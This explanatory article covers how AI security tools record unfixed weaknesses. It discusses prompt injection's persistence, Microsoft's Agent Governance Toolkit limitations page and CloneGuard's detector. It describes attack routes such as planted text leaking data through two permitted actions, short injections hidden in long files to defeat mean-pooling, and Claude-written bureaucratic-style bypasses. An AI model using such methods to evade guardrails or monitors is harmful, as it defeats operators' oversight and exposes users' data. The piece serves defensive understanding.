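# How security tools for AI record known weaknesses they have not fixed

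## What a known-limitations registry is and why some weaknesses stay open

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies that build products on these models put defences around them, such as guardrails, which are filters that check the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions. The people who maintain these defences usually know of attacks that still get through. Developers can correct some of the gaps because they come from ordinary programming mistakes, but nobody has a complete repair for those that come from how the model itself works.

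A known-limitations registry is a maintained public list of the attacks a security tool is known to miss and the things it does not protect. Projects use various names for the list, including "known issues", "limitations" and "threat model". In a hypothetical entry, the maintainers of a filter trained on English might record that it misses many attacks in other languages, and recommend that operators with customers abroad also restrict what the model can do.

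Software projects already keep several records of their faults, and a registry is easy to confuse with them. A bug tracker is a work queue. Users and developers file faults there, somebody takes each one up, and the item closes when the fix goes in or the project decides against it. A security advisory is a notice about a particular vulnerability, in which the vendor names the versions at risk and, normally, the update to install. A CVE entry gives a vulnerability a public identifier, so that a vendor, a scanner and a newspaper can all refer to the same fault. The CVE program aims to cover all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. A vendor can then publish a VEX statement, a machine-readable declaration of whether a given vulnerability affects a given product. (A product may contain a faulty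 library and never call the faulty function.)

These records mostly concern one identifiable fault that somebody can repair, whereas a registry entry can describe a whole class of attack and remain for as long as the tool exists.

### A report that ends in a fix

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness reports it privately and publishes only after the maintainer has had time to act. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles coordinated disclosures, and its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

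Suppose a researcher discovers that a chat application fails to check the names of uploaded files, so that one customer can read another's documents. She reports this to the vendor, where an analyst reproduces the fault and ranks it against the other reports in the queue. Developers find the faulty lines and look for other ways to reach them, because a report often describes only one path to a fault. They fix the code, test the change and package an update, and the researcher confirms that it works. The vendor obtains a CVE identifier. The vendor and researcher publish their advisories on an agreed day, and customers install the update. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also aims for everyone involved to disclose simultaneously in the cases it handles, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

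The sequence depends heavily on remediation. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* uses the US Department of Defense's definitions, in which remediation eliminates a vulnerability and mitigation reduces its impact without removing it. CERT/CC prefers a full fix in nearly all cases and regards mitigation advice as a temporary solution at best. That is sound for the file-name fault, which is an implementation flaw, meaning an error in ordinary program code or configuration. The developers can correct it and release the fix.

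### A report with no fix to wait for

Suppose the same researcher reports that text planted in an uploaded document can steer the application's model into disclosing parts of a conversation. The reporting channel still works. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, which passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for review and, where warranted, disclosure. The analyst can also reproduce the problem. But the developers find no faulty lines of code, because the upload code worked as intended and the model continued the text as its training had disposed it to. This is a model-level weakness, a failure that comes from how a trained model processes input, so no code patch removes it.

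Musser and colleagues, reporting on a July 2022 workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, warned that retraining a model to fix a weakness can be expensive, can make the model worse on harmless inputs, and may not be feasible. They also pointed out that models change often and that customers adapt them, so an attack or mitigation that works on one version may not work on the next. They expected developers to leave more systems online with known vulnerabilities, and that expectation has held up well since the workshop, which met before ChatGPT existed. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that co-hosted the workshop, wrote in its own summary that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only in part, so disclosures should put mitigations ahead of patches and should inform users as well as vendors.

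When a weakness has no fix, the private waiting period before disclosure has no natural end, and the vendor has no update to announce in an advisory. CVE and VEX also fit such weaknesses awkwardly, though proposals to extend them go back at least to the thought experiment in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021). The vendor can still record the weakness in a registry entry, along with the available mitigations and the residual risk that remains once they are in place. Whether publishing such an entry helps defenders more than attackers is disputed.

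A product can have both kinds of weakness. Suppose the chat application also lets its model send email without asking the customer. Developers can remove that permission, which reduces the damage a successful attack can do but leaves the model as easy to steer as before.

### Why prompt injection persists

The planted text in the example is a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the customer's question and the document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers can insert markers between the parts and train the model to respect them. This makes the model less likely to follow planted text but doesn't rule it out.

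Programmers can reliably prevent an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a careless program passes it on for execution. They send their own command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never executes the contents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that models have no such separation. The agency said that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" and thought it "very possible" that prompt injection would never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore asks security teams to manage prompt injection as a residual risk that no product fully removes.

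Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organization OWASP, gave much the same diagnosis in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports Fogel as saying that models have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between the operator's text, the user's text and retrieved content. Fogel works for an AI security company and has an interest in the problem staying prominent. The NCSC sells nothing, so its agreement counts for more. The NCSC's "very possible" is still a judgement about how language models are designed now, and a different design might separate instructions from data.

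### What a threshold can and cannot do

Many guardrails are classifiers, models trained to label an input as harmful or harmless. The classifier typically gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the guardrail blocks it.

In this example with invented numbers, a service receives 100 attack messages and 10,000 harmless ones in a day.

| Threshold | Attacks missed (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked (of 10,000) | Attacks as a share of all blocked messages |
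|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 800 | 11% |

When the operator lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3, the guardrail stops 27 more attacks but wrongly refuses 780 more harmless messages. This happens because the scores of attacks and harmless messages overlap. For example, the classifier may give a security student's honest question a higher suspicion score than a carefully worded attack. As long as any harmless message scores higher than any attack, no threshold can eliminate both missed attacks and wrong refusals. A better classifier reduces the overlap, so improving it is worthwhile. The operator could also eliminate missed attacks by blocking every message, but that would make the service unusable.

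The table makes the guardrail look better than it is, because it counts one day's attacks as if they would never change. A real attacker who fails can reword the message and try again. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a lower bound on the expected loss in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Let α be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, σ the probability that this adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however low the guard's average error on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand is hostile, half of those succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least $10,000 (invented numbers again), the expected loss is at least $5 per use.

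### Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, has argued that operators cannot close every gap a filter leaves by adding more rules. In June 2026, NIST announced the journal version of his paper and quoted his conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts."

Vassilev's proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Vassilev starts from an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many of these because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless padding. He then treats the guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with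 a proof that the procedure can verify. He proves that for every checker there is some true statement it never accepts.

The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a program searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. Storing n takes about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, the statement the checker had accepted for that prompt would be false, because a program shorter than n bits had produced it. So the checker can never accept the statement, even for the prompts of which it is true.

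Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy is less well supported than the theorem. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. The proof also searches the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that some procedure can list them. A filter that blocks every prompt stops every attack, so a correct version of the claim has to require that legitimate prompts get through.

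Amer and colleagues prove a result of that kind for outputs instead of prompts. If a model can produce every finite string, a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on every program that would perform a harmful action when run. Any guard enforcing that second policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

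The theorem by Amer and colleagues does not show how much protection a real guardrail gives. The infinitely many errors might all fall on strings that no model will ever produce, and Amer and colleagues state that the theorem sets no positive lower bound on average error. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard even exists in principle, since the forbidden outputs then form a finite list. Vassilev extends his theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. He adds that these limits are now so large that no organization could test every prompt that fits, which is a more persuasive point than the proof. He also notes that the proof contains no method for finding an attack, so defenders can still make attacks harder. NIST's announcement recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating defenses against each one found, and preparing to limit the damage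 and recover.

Amer and colleagues show, more hopefully, that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes everything a running program does and can stop each step. So a developer who cannot filter out all planted text can still bar the model from sending email. The NCSC's account of how models process text supports the claim that prompt injection will stay open better than Vassilev's theorem does.

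### How many serious findings get fixed

Cobalt sells penetration tests (attacks that customers commission on their own systems) and publishes yearly figures on what happens to the weaknesses its testers find. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports a 2026 resolution rate of 38.4% for high-risk findings in AI applications, the lowest of any type of system. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, was 77.3%. The AI rate was 21% a year earlier, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026).

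The data come from Cobalt's own paid tests. According to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company removed details that would identify clients and gave the records to Cyentia, a research firm, for independent analysis. Cyentia counts more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years, but that total covers systems of every kind, and neither company's summary gives the number of AI tests behind the 38.4%. Organizations that pay for penetration tests are also not a random sample, and a low repair rate is good publicity for a firm that sells more testing. Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often cannot fix directly, and recommends continuous testing.

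That explanation covers only part of the gap. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* lists dependence on the model's vendor alongside a shortage of staff who understand both security and AI, and immature security processes. Some of the findings are also ordinary implementation flaws that a programmer can correct. Prompt injection was the most frequent class in Cobalt's AI data, at 37.6%, but another 10.2% involved applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. The share of findings fixed also rose by 17 points in a year, so a good part of the backlog can evidently be fixed with effort. The 61.6% that stayed open includes both weaknesses that nobody can fix and ones that nobody has got round to fixing, and Cobalt's figure does not separate them.

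## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a list of what the tool does not do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send email, query a database or run code. In April 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Governance Toolkit, free open-source software that controls which actions an agent can take. When the model requests a tool, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts the request before it runs and allows or denies it according to the operator's rules. If the rules forbid deleting files, the ban holds even if an attacker has steered the model, provided that every request passes through the engine. Amer and colleagues showed that this kind of monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions.

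The launch post, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, promised much more. It presented the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for AI agents. It offered a classifier of the agent's intent as a defense against goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent to a different goal. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeated these claims. An operator who had read only these two articles could reasonably conclude that the toolkit stops prompt injection.

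Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* contradicts that conclusion. According to its first entry, the toolkit "does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning". In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. On 18 May 2026 the page had twelve numbered entries.

### What an entry contains

The fullest entries, such as entry 8 on passwords and access keys, have four parts. Under "what this means in practice", Microsoft explains that the toolkit blocks an agent from tools it isn't allowed to use, but does not track which keys the agent holds. In the "example gap", an agent receives an email key for one task and still has it during the next, so an attacker who takes over the agent then can use the key. The "mitigations available today" include keys that expire quickly. Under "what we're building", Microsoft lists a feature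 that automatically revokes keys when the agent changes task.

Entries 1, 7, 8 and 9 have all four parts. Entries 2, 10, 11 and 12 each lack one, and entries 3 to 6 do not use the template. Microsoft numbers the entries without grouping them, but they fall into four kinds.

| Kind of entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Model-level limit | 1: the toolkit does not detect corrupted reasoning or invented content |
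| Configuration risk | 9: the toolkit can run with no rules loaded; 12: agents' identifiers have two formats |
| Scope statement | 2: logs record attempts, not outcomes; 6: what the toolkit is not; 7: documents the agent reads; 8: credentials; 10: robots; 11: data streams |
| Product description | 3: speed; 4: complexity; 5: independence from Microsoft's cloud |

Half of the entries are scope statements, which identify where operators need another product. In entry 10, for instance, the toolkit approves a warehouse robot's move to a location where a person is standing, because it has no information about physical space. Software could close this gap, which does not result from the design of language models. Microsoft's current plans do not cover robots, but the company invites others to contribute.

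Only entry 1 is mainly about a model-level weakness. Entry 7 is closely related, because the toolkit does not check where retrieved documents come from, and those documents can contain planted text.

### Two permitted actions and one leak

Suppose a company's agent answers questions from the sales staff, and the company's rules allow it to read the customer database and post in Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent reads a document containing planted instructions and follows them. It requests to read the customer list and then to post it in a public channel. The engine allows both actions because the rules permit them, so the list becomes public and the toolkit's log shows two approved actions.

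Microsoft uses the same pair of permissions as the example in entry 1. The example doesn't need an attacker, since an agent could post the list by mistake.

Entry 1 combines two gaps that need different treatment. Improving the policy engine will not close the first, prompt injection. The second, the engine's failure to connect the two actions, is an ordinary limit of its design. A rule that forbids public posts once an agent has read the customer database needs only a record of the agent's earlier actions. At launch, Microsoft described the engine as stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between checks, and said this made the toolkit easy to run on many machines. The missing sequence check is probably one consequence of that design. Microsoft listed rules for whole sequences as under development, but such rules would catch only the sequences an operator had thought to forbid.

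The mitigations in entry 1 would do little against this leak:

- Operators can search outgoing text for fixed patterns. This catches card numbers and email addresses, but a list of company names has no fixed pattern.
- They can cap the number of tool calls, but this leak takes two.
- They can use a testing tool to look for prompt-injection weaknesses, which helps before deployment and blocks nothing afterwards.
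- They can add a guardrail such as Azure AI Content Safety, which will miss some attacks, as any classifier does.

The surest remedy is to take away one of the two permissions, but Microsoft does not list this remedy in entry 1. It is awkward to recommend because the agent may need both permissions to be of any use.

Entry 1 is also vague about the toolkit's existing detection. The notes for version 3.6.0 in Microsoft's *Releases* list a prompt-injection guard and a five-stage guardrail engine. Presumably these catch some planted text and miss the rest, but Microsoft gives no bypass rate in the entry, whereas CloneGuard's maintainers give one for their detector. An operator can learn from the entry that the protection is incomplete, but not whether it misses one attack in a hundred or one in two.

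### No rules loaded, every action allowed

Entry 9 describes a fault in the toolkit's default behavior, unrelated to how models work. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, the engine allows every action, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". But if the engine crashes while checking a rule, it denies the action.

The mistake is easy to make because a single line of code loads the rules in the minimal installation Microsoft shows in entry 4. A developer who leaves that line out gets the state described in entry 9. This is at odds with the advice Microsoft gave other projects in its launch post, to "make security the default, not an add-on".

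Microsoft recommends strict mode, in which the engine denies whatever no rule explicitly allows, and a command that checks whether rules are in force. It was also building a start-up warning and a dashboard indicator of what the toolkit actually enforces. All of these help, but Microsoft could remove most of the risk by making strict mode the default. A newly installed toolkit would then stop every agent until someone wrote rules for it. The likely objection is that this would annoy people who want to try the toolkit, but I expect many security teams would accept it. Entry 9 therefore records a product decision that the maintainers could reverse, rather than an unavoidable limit.

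Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, a companion document on the attacks the toolkit should withstand, adds a related risk. A rule that forbids a tool by name does not cover the same tool under a different name. According to Microsoft's *Changelog* (2026), a version released on 8 March added a list of more than 30 alternative names to prevent this. The later threat model still lists the problem and recommends strict mode, which is sensible because nobody can list every name a developer might choose.

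### Speed, simplicity and independence

Entry 5 is mostly sales copy, and entries 3 and 4 read that way at first. In entry 5, Microsoft says that the core packages need no Microsoft cloud service, can run anywhere, and keep data in standard formats. These may be good reasons to choose the toolkit, but none is a limitation. The entry does give a command readers can use to check the claim about cloud services.

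The launch post advertised checks that take less than 0.1 milliseconds. In entry 3, Microsoft explains that this figure covers only the rule check, which accounts for the whole delay only when a single agent runs in a single process. When agents on different machines exchange messages, the toolkit must also verify signatures and wait for the network. Microsoft tells operators to expect 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, at least 50 times the advertised figure. Although the entry is not about security, it belongs on the page because it would matter to an operator who planned around 0.1 milliseconds. Even after this correction, Microsoft (2026) was still advertising "sub-millisecond overhead" on 14 May for checks on actions that included messages between agents.

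In entry 4, Microsoft concedes that the full toolkit may be too much for simple uses and explains how to install less of it, which is ordinary product advice. The page as a whole is still a registry, since nine of its twelve entries describe something operators must handle themselves. It would be a better one if Microsoft moved entries 4 and 5 to the general documentation, so that readers looking for gaps did not have to skip them.

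### Where the entries come from

The page began as a reply to critics. The maintainers wrote that its first six entries answered "valid external critique", according to the project history attached to imran-siddique's *fix!: standardize DID method to did:agentmesh across all SDKs* (2026), a code change by the toolkit's creator. Entries 3 to 5 exist because the critics complained about speed, complexity and dependence on one vendor.

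Microsoft credits three later entries to outsiders: entry 7, on the documents that agents read, to Mojar AI; entry 8, on credentials, to Moltbook; and entry 9 to Periculo, which had examined the toolkit as an attacker would (a red-team analysis). Each credit is a single sentence with no date or description of what the analyst tested, so readers cannot tell whether the entry covers everything the analyst found. The credits are still useful because they give outsiders a reason to report gaps and show that the maintainers publish criticism under the critic's name.

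Microsoft also changed its claims in other documents because of criticism. On 9 April its threat model referred to "10/10" coverage of the OWASP risks. The maintainers later dropped that wording. According to the history in imran-siddique's code change, they also added a footnote to a product comparison, explaining that the score meant only that the toolkit had some component for each risk.

At the end of the limitations page, Microsoft asks readers to report missing limitations by opening an issue, a public post in the project's bug tracker. That works well for a gap like the one about robots. But posting a working bypass there would reveal it to attackers and maintainers at the same time. The documentation has a separate page for reporting vulnerabilities.

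### Entry 12 and version 4.0

The toolkit gives each agent an identifier that the agent can prove is its own. The identifiers begin with `did:mesh` in the Python and .NET versions and with `did:agentmesh` in the TypeScript, Rust and Go versions, so a rule written for one prefix does not match agents with the other. If an operator bans an action only for `did:mesh` agents, and the system allows whatever no rule forbids, a Go agent can still take that action. In entry 12, Microsoft warned of the mismatch, suggested rules that match both prefixes, and said it planned to adopt `did:agentmesh` everywhere in version 4.0.

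Version 4.0.0 came out on 1 June 2026, apparently without the change. Microsoft's release notes don't mention it for that version or for 4.1.0, which followed on 9 June. The notes for 4.0.0 describe another change that breaks existing installations, so they would probably have mentioned this one too if it had been included. On 7 June Microsoft's threat model still listed the mismatch among the remaining risks and referred readers to entry 12, in the same words as on 18 May. The threat model may have been out of date, but a draft technical specification dated 17 May also suggests that the change was left out. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) says the change is due in "a future version" and requires software to go on creating identifiers with the old prefix.

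The toolkit's creator, imran-siddique, had written the change in April and merged it into his own copy of the code on the 16th. Automated reviewers objected that existing identifiers would stop working, and recommended a transition period and a new major version number. Six days later, Microsoft released official version 3.2.0 and promised no breaking changes. The delay may well have been prudent, but it left operators exposed if they had read "planned for v4.0" and postponed their own workaround. When a version ships, maintainers need to update any entry that names it.

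Such a page is hard to keep current when a project publishes ten versions between 22 April and 9 June, as this one did. Entries 7 to 9 were missing at first because the maintainers approved a change that should have added them but contained no files, so they had to add them later. Other entries fell behind the software. On 18 May, entry 1 still listed a feature that lets agents declare their plans for approval as under development, ten days after Microsoft had announced what looks like the same feature in version 3.5.0. Listing a finished feature as unfinished is fairly harmless, since an operator who believes it will at worst add a control they do not need.

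Leaving a weakness off the list can do more damage. The April launch post promoted "execution rings", privilege levels meant to confine an agent, as the toolkit's protection against unwanted code execution. In the notes for version 3.6.0, published on 18 May, Microsoft described the rings as "previously stubs" (placeholder code) and said they now enforced real boundaries. Microsoft did not disclose the earlier lack of enforcement in any of the twelve entries, and in entry 10 it recommended the rings as a mitigation.

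Readers can also miss the entries that do exist. On 7 June the documentation site's menu linked to the threat model and the vulnerability-reporting page but not to the limitations page, and Microsoft's *Changelog* on the same site contained only the words "Documentation coming soon." The threat model refers readers to entries 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12 but not to entry 1, and its list of remaining risks omits both corrupted reasoning and harmful sequences of permitted actions.

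## CloneGuard: a prompt-injection detector that publishes a bypass rate

CloneGuard is a free, open-source tool that detects prompt injection aimed at coding agents, which read, write and run program code. Developers often use these agents on repositories (project folders) written by strangers, and any file in one may contain planted instructions. In a test that CloneGuard's maintainers published, an attacking model got past the detector in 5 of 30 attempts (16.7%). That is a small sample, and the result does not apply to the tool as a new user installs it.

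### From pattern rules to limits on tool calls

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has hooks, which run other programs at set points in its work. CloneGuard uses these hooks to scan instruction files as the agent loads them, each tool call before it runs, and the output of every tool, according to CloneGuard's *Architecture Overview*. CloneGuard separately scans the repository before the agent starts. The model does not control whether these checks run, so planted text cannot make it skip them.

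The check that needs the least compute is a set of 240 pattern rules that look for wording typical of known attacks. They scan a whole repository in under 50 milliseconds but miss most reworded attacks. On their own, they caught 23% of the attacks in one test reported in CloneGuard's *Evaluation Results*.

The second check is a small classifier, built on a language model called MiniLM, that runs on the developer's own computer. It scores how suspicious each text is, with a threshold that depends on the file. According to CloneGuard's *Detection Engine*, text in an agent's instruction file counts as suspicious from a score of 0.50, and text in a test file from 0.75. An optional third check passes the text to a large language model, which can interpret meaning better. The maintainers give no detection rate for this check in their published results.

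The last layer limits tool calls. CloneGuard can block writes to protected settings and stop the agent from switching the scanner off. It also keeps a record of earlier calls, which Microsoft's policy engine did not do at launch. If an agent reads a file of passwords and later tries to contact an outside site, CloneGuard can block the second step, no matter how many harmless steps came in between.

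The maintainers checked these sequence rules against 208,127 recorded sessions in which coding agents did ordinary work. One rule, for reading a sensitive file and then sending data out, raised five false alarms, so CloneGuard can enforce it. Another, for changing a build file and then running the build, raised 32,887, so it only produces a warning. Because the sessions contained no attacks, the test measured false alarms but not how many attacks the rules stop.

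CloneGuard flags a sample if any one signal raises an alarm, so each added signal can catch more attacks but also adds false alarms. Its *Evaluation Methodology* gives percentages for 185 attack samples and 234 harmless ones. These imply that the classifier alone caught about 145 attacks and flagged 36 harmless samples, while the combined system caught four more attacks (149) and flagged 16 more harmless samples (52). Most of the combined system's false alarms were warnings, and only about nine would have blocked anything.

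Two defaults weaken CloneGuard's protection. The shortest installation command leaves out the classifier, although the maintainers recommend including it. CloneGuard also starts in a trial mode that logs what it would have done but enforces nothing, according to CloneGuard's *Enforcement*. Trial mode is sensible while an operator measures false alarms, but someone who installs the basic version and leaves the defaults unchanged has only pattern rules that block nothing.

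### The gaps the maintainers list

CloneGuard's *Limitations* does not mention either default, although Microsoft discloses a comparable one in its own registry. The maintainers sort their entries into detection gaps, enforcement gaps and scope limitations.

The first detection gap listed is new attacks that evade both the patterns and the classifier, and its entry contains the 16.7% figure. The second is short attacks in long files. The third is planted instructions that look like normal coding advice, such as a request to remove a check on user input. A developer might legitimately write the same sentence, so the maintainers say this gap needs the large-model check. That check may help, but hostile text can also steer the large model that reads it.

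The last detection gap is false alarms, which occur because documents that describe attacks resemble attacks. The maintainers advise users to review such files and then approve them. They give no false-alarm rate in the entry, but they report one elsewhere for a related problem. On 144 tool outputs from an outside collection, CloneGuard caught every attack but also flagged 43% of the harmless outputs.

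The enforcement gaps are about what happens after detection fails:

- CloneGuard is not a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. It can put a suspicious call into one, but a call that it wrongly judges safe runs with the agent's normal permissions. To close this gap, operators would have to restrict every call, whatever the detector's verdict.
- CloneGuard checks a command before it runs and cannot see what the command does afterwards. Closing this gap would take a monitor that works during execution.
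- An attacker who can alter the agent's memory or running process is beyond the reach of a hook. Protection would have to come from the operating system or a separate machine.

The maintainers say that CloneGuard's scope excludes ordinary programming flaws and that it follows one agent at a time. Two agents could therefore each perform half of a leak without triggering a sequence rule, and catching them would require a record shared between sessions. The maintainers also call the rules for browser and financial agents experimental, because they have no recorded sessions of those agents to test against. More data could close that gap without a redesign.

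The list ends with advice to give agents few permissions, isolate them from the network, and open untrusted repositories in read-only containers. These measures still work when the detector misses an attack, so they matter more than any single improvement to it.

### Why a long file can hide a short attack

The maintainers call the detector's weakness against short attacks in long files "an architectural limitation of the classifier". MiniLM turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The classifier then averages these lists, a method called mean-pooling, and classifies the text based on the average.

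As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each token of an attack has a suspicion value of 1 and every other token has 0.1. A 20-token attack in a 40-token file produces an average of 0.55, which is above the 0.50 threshold. In a 1,000-token file, the same attack produces an average of 0.118, which is below it.

Lowering the threshold that far would flag almost every file. The maintainers could instead have the classifier score short passages separately and act on the highest score, but long files would then be more likely to raise false alarms. If each harmless passage independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless file of 100 passages would have a 63% chance of being flagged. The maintainers could also train a classifier that gives more weight to the most suspicious tokens. Either remedy would require redesigning the detector rather than adding another pattern rule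 or making a routine code fix. The gap is still easier to fix than prompt injection itself, because the maintainers can replace their classifier without waiting for a new kind of language model.

### Thirty attempts by Claude

In an adaptive red team, the attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. CloneGuard's maintainers gave AI models full knowledge of the detection rules and had them write text to evade detection. Anthropic's Claude wrote 30 texts, and five succeeded, a bypass rate of 16.7%. A model from Mistral, a French developer, also wrote 30, and none succeeded.

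All five of Claude's bypasses imitated bureaucratic documentation. The maintainers attribute them to mean-pooling, so the "novel attacks" entry and the entry on long files partly describe the same weakness. The classifier was evidently running during the test, but in their summary the maintainers do not say whether the optional large-model check was also on, or give the versions of the attacking models.

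Five successes in 30 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 35% for the true bypass rate. If Claude learned from one attempt to the next, the 30 texts were not independent trials and this interval is too narrow.

The project has several other miss rates for the same tool.

| Test | Attacks | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks from garak, an open-source scanner | 13,597 | 4.35% |
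| Samples designed to evade detection | 185 | 19.5% |
| Claude, adapting to the rules | 30 | 16.7% |
| Mistral, adapting to the rules | 30 | 0% |
| Three models combined | 118 | 2.5% |

The last row corresponds to three bypasses in 118 attempts, although Claude alone had five. The maintainers reclassified three initial bypasses as disputed after other AI models judged that the texts would not have worked as attacks. If those three were among Claude's five, Claude's rate would fall to two in 30, or 6.7%. The combined row may already leave out disputed cases, or it may describe a separate run; it is unclear from CloneGuard's summary which is true. The maintainers deserve credit for putting 16.7% on the limitations page when they could have used 2.5%.

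### From one attempt to ten

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 16.7%, the chance is 60% within five attempts and 84% within ten. The ten-attempt chance ranges from 44% to 99% across the rate's confidence interval, and is 50% at the possible corrected rate of 6.7%.

Attempts may not be independent, which could help or hurt the attacker. CloneGuard's patterns and classifier give the same text the same verdict every time, so repeating a failed text doesn't help. Variations on it may fail for the same reason, which would make ten attempts less likely to succeed than ten independent ones. Mistral's 30 failures also suggest that some attackers would keep failing for a long time.

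An attacker who learns does better than the formula predicts. All five of Claude's bypasses belonged to one class, so an attacker who knows that class probably starts with a bypass rate well above 16.7%. Since CloneGuard is free software, attackers can test it privately, and the victim may see only the attempt that works. I think this matters more for CloneGuard than clustered failures do, and I would treat 84% as too low an estimate for a determined attacker.

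### Repeated attempts in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety and security tests. Some of Anthropic's cards give the success rate of prompt injection for different numbers of attempts, so readers can compare the measured rates with those calculated with the independence formula.

The success rate of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, including a test in which the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced results that include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

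| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because test scenarios differ in difficulty. Attackers break the easy ones early, so later attempts go to scenarios where the model resists well. Opus 4.6 had nearly the same single-attempt rate as CloneGuard, and if attempts were independent, it would have reached 79% after eight attempts instead of 200.

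CloneGuard's 84% could be too high for the same reason, but it isn't directly comparable to the rate in a system card. CloneGuard's maintainers count any text their detector misses, even if the agent would then ignore it, whereas a system card reports attacks that succeed against the model. An attack on someone who runs Claude Code with CloneGuard has to get past both the detector and the model. Multiplying the two rates could underestimate how often that happens, because a text that fools the detector may also be unusually good at fooling the model.

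Anthropic's newest results are much better. Attacks on Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, the security firm behind this benchmark, works closely with the companies whose models it tests. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, and British and American government institutes co-wrote the report on its public prompt-injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

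The card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card, so 2.0% is a rough upper bound for the newer model on the same test. Anthropic also warns in the summary that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

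### What a rate adds to a warning, and when it goes stale

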